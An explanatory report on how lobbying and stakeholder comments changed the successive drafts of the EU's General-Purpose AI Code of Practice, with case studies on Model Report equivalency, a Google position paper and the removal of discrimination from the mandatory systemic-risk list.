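# How stakeholder input changed the drafts of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

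## What is the Code, and how did comments reach its authors?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that explains how developers of large AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts wrote three public drafts and a final text, which was published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, counted over 1,400 participants in the process. They were AI companies, civil society groups, academics, rightsholders and member state governments, and they wanted different things. The text changed a great deal between the first draft and the last, and accounts differ on who brought about the changes.

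Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies and bodies that sign have a simpler relationship with the regulator, which checks whether they keep to the Code. Everyone else has to show compliance with the Act by other adequate means. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, as Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) noted in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service.

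### What the AI Act requires

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market.

Article 53 covers every provider. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), which recruited participants for the drafting, lists four duties under it:

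- keep technical documentation of the model up to date, and hand it to the AI Office (the Commission unit in charge of these rules) or to national authorities on request
- give information to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own systems
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

The AI Office wrote the template for that last summary itself, in a parallel process. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights and architecture public are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

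Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and assess and mitigate the systemic risks. They must also protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and track and report serious incidents.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. Much of the later argument depended on this definition, which covers harm to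 fundamental rights, but only if the risk is specific to the most capable models. The AI Office's call paraphrased the definition loosely, so that it reads as if high-impact capabilities, market reach or harmful effects would each be enough.

To decide which models are in scope, the Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The experts drafting the Code assumed that only a small number of models and companies would be covered. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) warned that later drafts might need a system of tiers if this assumption proved wrong.

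The duties do not specify which tests an engineer should run, or when. Marcelin and Apraxine describe them as high-level obligations that companies can meet by different technical means. EU product law usually leaves such detail to harmonised standards, which official standardisation bodies write. No such standard existed for general-purpose models, and the duties were due to apply from 2 August 2025. Article 56 therefore required the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" a code of practice, to be ready by 2 May 2025. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, calls the arrangement co-regulation that resembles standard-setting but lacks a specific mandate and an established body to do the work. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could impose "common rules" of its own, according to the law firm Slaughter and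 May (2025).

Article 56 lets the AI Office invite all providers to take part in drawing up the Code, while civil society, academia and other industry "may support the process". The AI Office relied on this difference when it gave providers their own meetings.

### The thirteen chairs and the AI Office

The AI Office split the work among four working groups and appointed either one chair or two co-chairs for each, along with vice-chairs. In this report, "the chairs" means all thirteen chairs, co-chairs and vice-chairs.

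| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (transparency), Alexander Peukert (copyright) | Rishi Bommasani (transparency), Céline Castets-Renard (copyright) |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
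| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Group 1 covered Article 53, and the other three divided Article 55 among them. Most of the chairs are academics. According to the biographies in the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), Peukert and Castets-Renard are law professors, Bengio won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, and Schaake sat in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019. Zacherl and Rajkumar both helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute.

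The final text has three chapters, which the Commission describes as "separately authored". Oliver and Bommasani signed the transparency chapter, and Peukert and Castets-Renard signed the copyright chapter. All nine members of groups 2 to 4 signed the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Because different people wrote the chapters, an explanation that fits the copyright chapter may not fit the safety chapter.

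The AI Office chose the unpaid chairs from volunteers, who had to declare their interests and have no financial stake. Under its call, their main task was to synthesise participants' submissions, moderate discussion and deliver drafts. The final Code was to "reflect the different submissions as far as possible" while implementing the law convincingly. The second condition allowed the chairs to turn down a popular request, though how much they relied on their own views is a separate question.

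The AI Office's formal role was only to facilitate, but it also decided who could take part, ran the surveys and took the minutes, and its call allowed it to hire contractors to consolidate the input. Under the call, group 2 was to work out its list of systemic risks "based on a proposal by the AI Office". In a list in the second draft, the chairs credited the office with legal advice, but the equivalent list in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) omits it. Once the Code was finished, the AI Office assessed its adequacy together with the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The AI Office now supervises the companies that signed. So a passage that looks like the chairs' response to comments may have started as a suggestion from the AI Office.

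### The timeline

The dates below come mainly from the drafts' opening statements and the European Commission's process page, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Date | Event | Written comments |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | AI Office opens the consultation and the call for participants | 427 submissions by September |
| 30 September 2024 | Kick-off plenary, nearly 1,000 attendees | |
| 23 October 2024 | First provider workshop | |
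| 14 November 2024 | First draft: 22 measures | 354 responses, due 28 November |
| 18–22 November 2024 | Working group meetings, then plenary | |
| 27 November, 10 and 11 December 2024 | Chairs meet member state experts, the AI Board and the European Parliament | |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft: 21 commitments | 336 responses, due 15 January 2025 |
| 13–27 January 2025 | Working group meetings, provider workshops, member state experts, plenary | |
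| Week of 17 February 2025 | Planned date of the third draft | |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft: 18 commitments | Due 30 March; no separate count |
| 17–28 March 2025 | Working group meetings, fourth round of provider workshops, plenary | |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline passes without a Code | |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text: 12 commitments | |
| 1 August 2025 | AI Office and AI Board publish their assessment of the Code as adequate | |
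| 2 August 2025 | The Act's duties for providers begin to apply | |

The third draft came about three weeks late and the final text ten weeks late, partly for reasons involving governments and EU institutions. The Commission's power to enforce the duties with fines began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves.

After the first survey closed, the chairs had three weeks to deal with 354 responses before the second draft appeared. They warned that feedback included in that draft might not survive, and that where something had stayed the same, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". An unchanged passage in December 2024 is therefore poor evidence that the chairs had rejected a request. They had almost eight weeks before the third draft and more than fourteen before the final text. COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) pointed out that the third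 draft was the last version open to consultation. The longest stretch of rewriting therefore took place with no further draft for participants to comment on.

The third draft drew more responses than the first or the second, judging by the Commission's total of over 1,600 written submissions. The AI Office gave the same total in its closing message to participants and described it as feedback "across three drafting iterations". CEPIC, the picture agencies' association, reproduced that message in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If the total includes the opening consultation, the known counts add up to 1,117, which leaves at least 480 or so for the third draft. If it covers only the three drafts, more than 900 are left for the third.

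The number of top-level items fell with every version, from 22 to 21, 18 and 12, but it is a bad measure of how demanding the Code was. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had measures, sub-measures and a planned third level of key performance indicators (KPIs), most of which were still missing. It also included open questions to readers throughout. The second draft renamed the levels commitments, measures and KPIs. The total fell by one because this draft combined five measures on transparency and copyright into two commitments, even though the part on systemic risk grew from 17 items to 19.

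The third draft had two commitments on transparency and copyright and 16 on safety and security. The chairs dropped KPIs and told readers not to expect them in the final version, saying they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. They also added a single form on which providers could record the required documentation. The final text has one commitment on transparency, one on copyright and ten on safety and security. Marcelin and Apraxine count 40 measures under these commitments, with three on transparency, five on copyright and 32 that apply only to the small group of companies with the most advanced models.

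### How each channel worked

The European AI Office's *Future-Proof AI Act* (2024) announced the opening consultation, which anyone could answer. The consultation included targeted questions on transparency, copyright, systemic risk and the later review of the Code, and each respondent could upload one further document. The answers were to "form the basis" of the first draft.

After that, only members of the plenary could comment through the official channels. To join, an organisation had to be in the EU's Transparency Register, the public list of groups that lobby its institutions. Companies needed existing or planned operations in the EU. Civil society and rightsholder organisations needed a presence there and had to represent a wider group. The AI Office therefore encouraged individual publishers, for example, to work through an association. Academics and other independent experts could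 join from anywhere, in their own name.

The written survey was the most detailed channel. On the form for the first draft (European AI Office, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2024), participants rated the whole draft from 1 to 5, then gave each measure and sub-measure one of four verdicts, from "removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be". Three text boxes followed for their reasons, suggested improvements and a KPI they would add. Each organisation could submit only one answer, so its contact person first had to merge the views of all its representatives.

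The form allowed 2,000 characters for each answer on transparency and copyright, but only 500, or roughly 80 words, for each answer on the list of systemic risks and on risk assessment. A participant with a long argument about systemic risk had to put it in an attachment. Some questions also steered the answers. The form asked which risks the chairs should add to the main list, and it asked only providers which items of documentation would cost them most and which they would rather not see made public.

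The working groups met online, once per group for each draft, except that group 1 held separate sessions on transparency and copyright in January 2025. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) describes how participants spoke and put questions to the chairs, and how the chairs questioned them through interactive polls. In the second round, the group 4 and copyright sessions took place on 16 and 17 January, after the written survey had closed on the 15th, so participants could not use the survey to follow up on what they had heard there.

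The plenary brought all the groups together. After each round of meetings, participants heard a summary of the groups' discussions, so the plenary was used more for reporting back than for negotiating the text. The AI Office also planned a closing plenary where providers could say whether they expected to use the Code.

Only model providers could attend the provider workshops. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers to begin workshop discussions on EU code of practice* (2024) reported that OpenAI, Google and Meta were among the companies invited to the first, on 23 October 2024. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) set out a plan for an opening session with all four groups, followed by one discussion of systemic risk and another of transparency and copyright. The chairs would lead with guiding questions, some based on the providers' consultation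 responses. Under Chatham House rules, participants could repeat what they had heard but not reveal who had said it.

This first workshop came three weeks before the first draft. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) named the public consultation and the provider workshop as two sources for that draft. Providers, who also had seats in the plenary, then had further workshops in each of the three drafting rounds, and other participants complained about the imbalance.

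Civil society organisations got a workshop of their own only near the end, when two of the three drafting rounds were over. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) says the chairs planned to invite them and downstream industry to additional sessions. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), dated 1 April, the European consumer organisation BEUC thanked the chairs for organising one with civil society.

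The chairs met separately with national governments and the European Parliament. On 27 November 2024 they presented the first draft to a steering group of national experts under the AI Board. They briefed the full Board on 10 December. The next day they met the working group that Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees had set up to follow the Act. Further meetings with the national experts were planned for January and March 2025. Member state representatives could also fill in the survey, which had a category for them. The Commission's account of the three 2024 meetings records what the chairs presented but not what anyone said in reply.

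### What the public can read

All four versions of the Code and the chairs' opening statements to the three drafts are public, but most of the comments are not. The AI Office reserved the right to publish contributions to the opening consultation and promised a summary of the results, based on aggregated data and without direct quotes. It treated responses to the first-draft survey as confidential under the Vademecum, the rulebook for participants. It promised "high-level" minutes of the provider workshops to members of the plenary rather than to the public, and under the Chatham House rules those minutes would not include names.

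That leaves the submissions that participants published themselves. The digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2024) and the think tank Center for Data Innovation (2024) released their answers to the opening consultation. ACT (2024), an industry association, published its completed survey on the first draft, and BEUC published its comments on the third. Organisations that publish their submissions are unlikely to be typical of those that took part. A company that made its case only in a workshop or a confidential survey response may have influenced the text just as much without leaving a public record.

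## What would show that a submission caused a change?

An organisation may ask for a change and see it in the next draft without having caused it. Political scientists who study lobbying therefore distinguish preference attainment, which is how close an outcome comes to what a group wanted, from influence, which means that the outcome would have been different if the group had said nothing. Anyone can check preference attainment by comparing documents, but checking influence requires working out what would have happened without the group's input.

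*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008), by the political scientist Andreas Dür, compares three methods: checking how closely outcomes match groups' positions (preference attainment), asking participants and observers who had influence, and tracing a decision step by step through documents and interviews. A match between positions and outcomes doesn't show what caused it. Asking people measures reputations, and lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate their success to clients and play it down in public. Tracing shows causes best, but it takes a lot of work for each decision and tends to miss what happens in private meetings. Dür recommends combining the methods.

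In *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis* (2009), Heike Klüver tested software for measuring preference attainment across many groups at once. It places submissions and the resulting Commission proposal on a common scale, based on the words they contain. The Code's four dated texts would give this method a clear before and after, but most of the 690 survey responses to the first two drafts are confidential. A single scale would also hide cases where a company got what it wanted on one provision but not on another, so the comparison has to be made provision by provision.

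### Tests for a cause

Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) describes two tests used in process tracing, the step-by-step method, to judge how much a piece of evidence proves. Failing a hoop test nearly rules an explanation out, but passing it proves little. A smoking-gun test strongly confirms an explanation that passes, but failing it barely weakens the explanation, because most causes leave no such evidence.

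Let H be the claim that a submission caused a change, and E a piece of evidence. Finding E multiplies the odds of H by P(E | H) / P(E | not H). In a hoop test, P(E | H) is close to 1, so not finding E counts heavily against H. In a smoking-gun test, P(E | not H) is close to 0, so finding E counts heavily in favour of H.

For the Code, a claim of influence has to pass three hoop tests:

- the group made its request before the change appeared
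- the request reached the chairs, or someone who could pass it on to them
- the previous draft did not already contain what the group wanted

The third is the easiest to forget, because lobbying papers tend to describe a draft in the worst light. The first needs some leeway, because the survey on the second draft was evidently still accepting answers after its noon deadline. COMMUNIA (2025), a group that campaigns for the public domain, published a response time-stamped 19:55 on 15 January, almost eight hours late.

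A statement by the chairs that they changed a passage because of an objection would probably be strong evidence that a submission caused the change. So would distinctive wording that appears in a submission and then, for the first time, in the next draft.

These tests give three levels of confidence. An attribution is documented if the drafters stated the cause. It is probable if the wording and timing match and the rival causes are weak. It is possible if someone asked for the change but other causes fit as well. Each level applies to one supposed source of a change, so the same change can have several levels. For example, the chairs may have documented that "respondents" prompted a change, while attributing it to companies is only probable and attributing it to any one company is only possible.

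### Which evidence counts for most

The table ranks the available kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The chairs' explanations of changes | That an objection led to a change | They seldom identify who objected |
| Distinctive shared wording | That text travelled from a submission into a draft | Several groups may have used the same wording |
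| Leaked or disclosed lobbying papers | What a group wanted, when, and whom it told | They do not show what the recipient did |
| Interviews and investigations | Access, pressure and what happened in closed meetings | Memory and self-interest |
| Timing alone | That a request came too late to matter | Most requests pass |

The best source is a set of 19 boxes headed "Explanation of changes" in the second draft published by the European Commission. The chairs referred to some kind of feedback in 15 boxes and gave only their own aims in the other four. They attributed a specific concern to a type of participant in only four of those 15 boxes, and each time it was providers. They never named an organisation.

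All 19 boxes are in one draft's part on systemic risk, with none in the sections on transparency and copyright or in the final text. Documented attributions will therefore cluster in that part, which reflects where the chairs explained themselves more than where lobbying worked. The boxes are also the chairs' own account, and the chairs had good reason to look responsive to people whose cooperation they needed. But they also had to defend the text to all sides, and inventing an objection would have been risky because participants could check it against their own submissions.

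Investigations can uncover evidence that submission forms leave out. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* covered a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying. The two groups concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process. Such advantages make influence more plausible, but they do not show that a meeting changed a particular sentence of the Code.

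Companies sometimes provide evidence of their own. In *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a joint paper marked confidential, several providers thanked the chairs for considering their concerns about the first draft and acknowledged "some clarifications" in the second. This fits with the boxes that mention providers, but it is also a polite opening to a paper that asks for more changes.

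### Rival causes

The most common problem is that many groups asked for the same change. After the third draft, twelve digital associations told the Commission that the draft's reporting duties were still too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The German industry federation BDI made much the same complaint in *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). If the final text has lighter reporting duties, nobody can credit the change to any one group. Wording that appears in both a submission and the final text does not always identify the source either, because Google's and Microsoft's papers contain some identical wording.

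Drafters also anticipate objections. In the second draft, the chairs set a level of protection against theft of model weights and added that they expected feedback on it. Drafters who foresee a complaint may soften a passage before anyone complains, so stakeholders can influence the text without submitting anything. Or drafters may start with a demanding version to leave room for concessions. A company will then regard the change as a victory, even though the drafters had been ready to make it from the start.

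The law is another possible cause. Providers told the chairs that publishing Model Reports, in which they show how they assessed and limited a model's risks, was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The chairs eased the duty in the second draft. They may have done so because of pressure from the companies or because they agreed that the duty went beyond the Act, and the box on this change is consistent with both. In the same draft, the AI Office added its own notice suggesting that parts of the list of systemic risks might belong in its guidelines instead. It gave the legal reason that systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign.

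The political climate also changed during the drafting. By early 2025, lobbyists could appeal to the Commission's own aim of simplifying rules. An official who already shared that aim could have pressed for a shorter Code without reading any submissions.

Some changes completed unfinished work. The chairs described the first draft as "light in detail", so many additions in the second draft would have come anyway, though participants could affect their form. A change that matches a public request may also have come from one of hundreds of confidential requests, any of which may have been earlier, clearer or more persuasive.

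### A documented case: the report used inside the company

The European Commission's first draft, from November 2024, required a provider to write a Safety and Security Report, later renamed the Model Report, for each model with systemic risk. The provider was to base its decisions about developing and releasing the model on this report. Sub-Measure 13.8, headed "Equivalency", required any report shared with the AI Office to be the same as the one used internally for those decisions.

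Under 13.8, the AI Office would have read the same report as a company's decision-makers. Otherwise, a company could write one report for its executives and another for the regulator, and the second might leave out doubts that were prominent in the first.

The second draft, published five weeks later, omitted the rule. The chairs explained that some respondents had advised against it because it was onerous and would harm internal decision-making. The chairs said that legal departments, for example, might start to require strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. If everything in an internal report goes to the regulator, a cautious lawyer will want to control what gets into it, and the company may know less about its own model as a result.

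In place of the rule, the chairs pointed to Measure 5.3, which requires a Model Report to contain the reasoning and information behind a decision to deploy, with a "clear chain of reasoning" from the evidence to the company's safety claims. The report must also state the conditions under which its conclusions would no longer hold. This is weaker than the rule because the company can now write a separate document for the AI Office. The AI Office still gets an argument it can test, but has less assurance that the same argument persuaded the company's management.

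The case passes every test. The first draft contained the rule, participants objected to it between the two drafts through the official survey or meetings, and the chairs said they removed it in response.

The source of the objection is less certain. Providers probably raised it, since they would have had to hand over the reports, and the example about legal departments describes a company's internal workings. But the chairs attributed this point to "some respondents", while in other boxes they wrote "providers", so people outside the companies may have raised it too. No evidence links the removal to any single company.

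It is also unclear why the objection worked. The chairs may have given way to organisations whose signatures they wanted, or they may have decided that the rule would defeat its own purpose. The argument about legal departments is serious, and a safety researcher could have made it. Evidence that an objection caused a change therefore doesn't prove that the chairs gave in to pressure.

### A harder case: Google's paper in the German lobby register

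Germany's lobby register (Lobbyregister) publishes position papers that organisations have sent to the federal government and parliament. One of them, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, is a two-page critique of the second draft with no named author. The register's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025) lists Google Germany GmbH as the organisation that filed it and the federal finance ministry as the recipient. Google sent it on 17 February 2025.

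The same entry lists five other papers by date and recipient. Google sent the economy ministry 11 pages on 23 October 2024, the day of the first provider workshop, and 102 pages on 15 January 2025, the day the survey on the second draft closed. The joint position paper went to the digital ministry on 25 February. The finance ministry received a seven-page paper together with the two-page one, and members of the Bundestag received a one-page version in German the same day.

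Google changed its description of the working groups' leaders to suit its readers, telling the ministry that they were "members of civil society" but calling them academic experts on its German page, *AI Act Code of Practice*. That page also objects to mandatory third-party assessments at every step of development. The second draft required third-party assessment only for some risks and under set conditions, so the baseline for identifying a change has to be the earlier draft itself, not a lobbyist's description of it.

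The table lists eleven requests from the two-page paper, some phrased as complaints. It leaves out requests that are too general to check, such as making the provisions "workable", and requests about the template for summarising training data, which the AI Office wrote separately. "Partly met" covers both small and large concessions.

| Google's request | Already in the second draft? | Third draft | Final text |
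|---|---|---|---|
| Only reasonable efforts when checking third-party datasets | Yes | Met | Met |
| Only reasonable efforts to follow opt-outs | Mostly | Partly met | Partly met |
| No copyright duties with effect outside the EU | No | Unmet | Unmet |
| No mandatory third-party risk assessment | No, though conditions limited it | Unmet | Unmet |
| A risk list confined to what providers can mitigate in the model | Partly | Partly met | Partly met |
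| Size bands instead of exact parameter counts | No | Partly met | Partly met |
| Less detail on computing power and energy | No | Partly met | Partly met |
| Less detail on training data | No | Partly met | Partly met |
| Public reporting only where proportionate and necessary | Partly | Partly met | Partly met |
| References to trade secrets, privacy and security | Largely | Met | Met |
| KPIs that do not dictate methods | No | Met | Met |

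Both later texts met three of Google's requests in full, six in part and two not at all. But the second draft had already met two of the three. It called for "reasonable and proportionate efforts" when providers check third-party datasets, and it mentioned trade secrets or sensitive commercial information in several places. For opt-outs, the second draft called for "best efforts", except that crawlers had to obey robots.txt, the standard file that lists which parts of a website they may not visit.

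Google also said the KPIs would create perverse incentives. Some KPIs were qualitative, but others set numerical targets. One would have had large providers spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety work, and another would have had them share guidance on collecting evidence with ten other parties. The chairs dropped all KPIs from the third draft, which is more than Google had asked for in this paper. However, they had called the KPIs preliminary in the second draft and strongly encouraged feedback on them, and they wanted a simpler text. Other respondents may also have made the same criticism, so it is possible, but not established, that Google's paper caused the change.

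The request for size bands is more specific, so a match with the final text is stronger evidence of influence. The second draft required providers to disclose the total number of parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns in training) to both the AI Office and downstream companies. The final documentation form has size ranges, as well as a figure for the AI Office rounded to two significant digits. But someone trying to reconcile disclosure with secrecy could easily have thought of ranges without Google's suggestion, so it is again only possible that Google's submission caused the change.

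The chairs had no power to grant some requests. An annex to the Act requires documentation of computing resources and energy consumption, so the chairs could reduce the detail required but could not drop the subject. According to the recitals, the explanatory part of the Act, the duty to have a copyright policy applies wherever training takes place. Lawmakers had therefore already settled the point when Google sought an exemption for effects outside the EU, and its failure to get one reveals little about its influence.

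The third-party assessment requirement is the clearest evidence that Google could not dictate terms. Google objected strongly and the law left some room for argument, but the requirement stayed. Other participants had argued for the opposite of what Google wanted, as the chairs recorded in the second draft.

The paper itself is unlikely to have caused any change. It went to a finance ministry a month after the survey had closed. Heuking's *The practical guide to general-purpose AI models* (2025) noted that the third draft was planned for the week the paper was sent, but the draft came out 22 days later. The ministry could have raised Google's points in Brussels in that time, but no record shows that it did. Google also had a seat in the plenary and invitations to the provider workshops, so the chairs had probably heard these arguments already. The tally measures what happened to Google's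 positions, which the company pressed through several channels.

The tally is a crude measure because it counts every request the same, whether the request concerns a rounded number or outside testing of a dangerous model. The marks also depend on which draft is the baseline, so Google's gains between the first and second drafts do not appear. The tally also does not account for bargaining. A company that asks for more than it expects may get all it wanted when only half of its request is met.

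Other reactions to the final text also fit a mixed result. Google wrote, when it announced that it would sign, that the final text served Europe's economic and innovation aims better than the initial draft. It still objected to departures from EU copyright law, and The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* also reports objections to slow approvals and the disclosure of trade secrets. On the opposite side, Initiative Urheberrecht, a German alliance of authors and artists, complained in *Erste Einschätzung des finalen Code of Practice vom 10.7.2025* (2025) that providers have to give only general information about the origin and type of their training data. A request about training data that counts as partly met for Google was therefore largely a defeat for the people whose work is in that data.

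## Why did discrimination and other rights risks leave the mandatory list?

Every version of the Code has a mandatory list of systemic risks that each signatory with a model in scope must assess, whatever other risks it identifies. Large-scale discrimination was on the list in the first two drafts. The chairs removed it in the third and did not restore it in the final text. Google and Microsoft had asked for the change, while civil society groups and several of the politicians who negotiated the AI Act protested. The chairs said they were following the Act's definition of systemic risk, which allows their reading but does not require it.

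### The lists in the four texts

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
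| Discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Conditional | Screening |
| Privacy | Optional | Must consider | Conditional | Screening |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Must consider | Conditional | Screening |
| Entries on the mandatory list | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

"Conditional" means that signatories had to assess the risk only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. "Screening" means that signatories must consider the risk when they list possible systemic risks, but may then rule it out. The sixth entry in the first draft was automated AI research, which the chairs later merged into loss of control.

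The mandatory list in the European Commission's first draft included one line on large-scale illegal discrimination against "individuals, communities, or societies". Below the list was a provision that signatories "may identify further systemic risks", with examples that included large-scale privacy infringements and harm to fundamental rights. The chairs also asked readers how the list should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

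The digital rights group CDT (2024) objected that the draft listed discrimination last and defined it narrowly. It also said the draft left privacy and sexually abusive content unaddressed. The draft did mention privacy, though only as something a company could choose to consider.

In the European Commission's second draft, the entry on discrimination was longer, with examples of companies using models in high-stakes automated decisions and of a biased model passing illegal patterns on to many products built with it. The entry excluded intentional misuse. Privacy, surveillance and the two kinds of sexual imagery went into a group of additional risks that signatories "commit to considering". The second draft was stricter on these risks because a commitment had replaced "may". CDT had wanted something like this and its comments may have caused the change, but the chairs had raised the question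 of sexual imagery themselves and would have had to answer it anyway.

The first draft's list already had two levels, and the second draft made the lower one stricter. From November 2024 onwards, companies could have asked the chairs to move discrimination to the lower level. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's investigation of company lobbying, *Coded for Privileged Access*, instead dates the two-level list to the second draft and adds that this hierarchy gave lobbyists a new opening.

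The European Commission's third draft moved discrimination into an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration", along with privacy and sexual imagery. Critics said this made the risks optional. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) called the change "UNACCEPTABLE". The human rights group WITNESS wrote in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the draft's changes undermined fundamental rights.

The draft contradicted itself on whether companies had to assess risks outside the mandatory list. Under Measure II.3.1, signatories "shall" select any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee, if it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, so a company that found such a risk would have had to assess it. But the chairs' note on the appendix described risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future", and the critics had also understood assessment to be optional.

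Some critics also overstated how much had changed. Discrimination came off the mandatory list, but privacy and sexual imagery had never been on it. For those two, the third draft weakened the text less, replacing a commitment to consider them with a duty to consider them "as appropriate".

### Manipulation stayed, with a changing definition

The manipulation entry is the only part of the mandatory list that has always covered some harm to rights and democracy. In the first draft, it included disinformation, election interference and loss of trust in the media. The second draft kept election interference and added campaigns that distort public discourse.

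The third draft defined manipulation as distorting people's behaviour so that they take decisions they would not otherwise have taken, causing significant harm on a large scale. The chairs tied this to the Commission's guidelines on the manipulative AI systems that the Act bans. The draft dropped elections and public discourse from the entry and put "risk to democratic processes" in the appendix with discrimination. The entry did mention the exploitation of people "based on protected characteristics", such as ethnicity or religion, so one narrow form of discriminatory harm stayed on the mandatory list.

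The final text widened the definition again. It covers the distortion of "behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and says that such capabilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. A company now has to assess whether its model could help someone mislead voters, but does not automatically have to assess whether it would rate job applicants differently by ethnicity.

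### What the final text requires

Measure 2.1 in the final text by Samwald and colleagues tells signatories to identify systemic risks in two ways. One is simply to include the four "specified" risks in the table's first four rows. The other is a process for finding further risks:

1. The company lists risks that could come from its model and could be systemic. It starts from five types, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
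2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
3. It decides which of them are systemic risks from this model.

For the first step, the final text gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and information, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. This wording is firmer than "for potential consideration", but it does not clearly require signatories to put every example on the list.

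A company can exclude a rights risk at the second step. The final text names three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk, taken from the Act, and the first is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Suppose a company's tests show that its new model favours some ethnic groups when it ranks job applicants. If the company concludes that older and weaker models do the same, it can decide that this bias is not a systemic risk and assess it no further. It still has to describe its identification process in the Model Report, so the AI Office can question the reasoning.

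If the company decides the risk is systemic, it must develop scenarios, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether the risk is acceptable, as it would for cyber offence. The only difference is that it must define measurable risk tiers for the four specified risks, but may use other criteria for any other risk if tiers are unsuitable.

The third draft made risk tiers optional for risks outside the mandatory list. The second draft had required tiers for every identified risk, including a tier at which the risk would be unacceptable. A signatory that identified illegal discrimination as a risk would have had to specify the level at which it became unacceptable. The chairs attributed the change to feedback from stakeholders in general.

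Rights risks therefore came back into the Code through the identification process, but not onto the mandatory list. Every signatory in scope has to look for them and makes the first decision about whether they count as systemic risks.

### Who asked for the removal?

Google and Microsoft both argued that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move to the list of optional risks, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The group saw confidential papers that the two companies had sent to member states and found the request worded identically in both companies' papers. It concluded that the companies had coordinated their positions in detail and "got their way" in the third draft.

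The investigation gives no dates for the papers, but they use the phrase "large-scale, illegal discrimination", which is the heading in the second draft. The first draft had "Large-scale discrimination". The companies were therefore probably responding to the second draft, and they would have had little reason to send the request after the third had granted it. Since the second draft had not already made the change they wanted, the timing is consistent with their request having influenced the third.

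The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies worked from a shared text, which could have come from direct coordination, a trade association or a draft circulated among several providers. Nobody has reported finding the same words in the third draft or in the chairs' explanation of it, so the wording is weak evidence that the companies caused the removal. The papers went to governments, but both companies could have made the same request in the survey or in a provider workshop.

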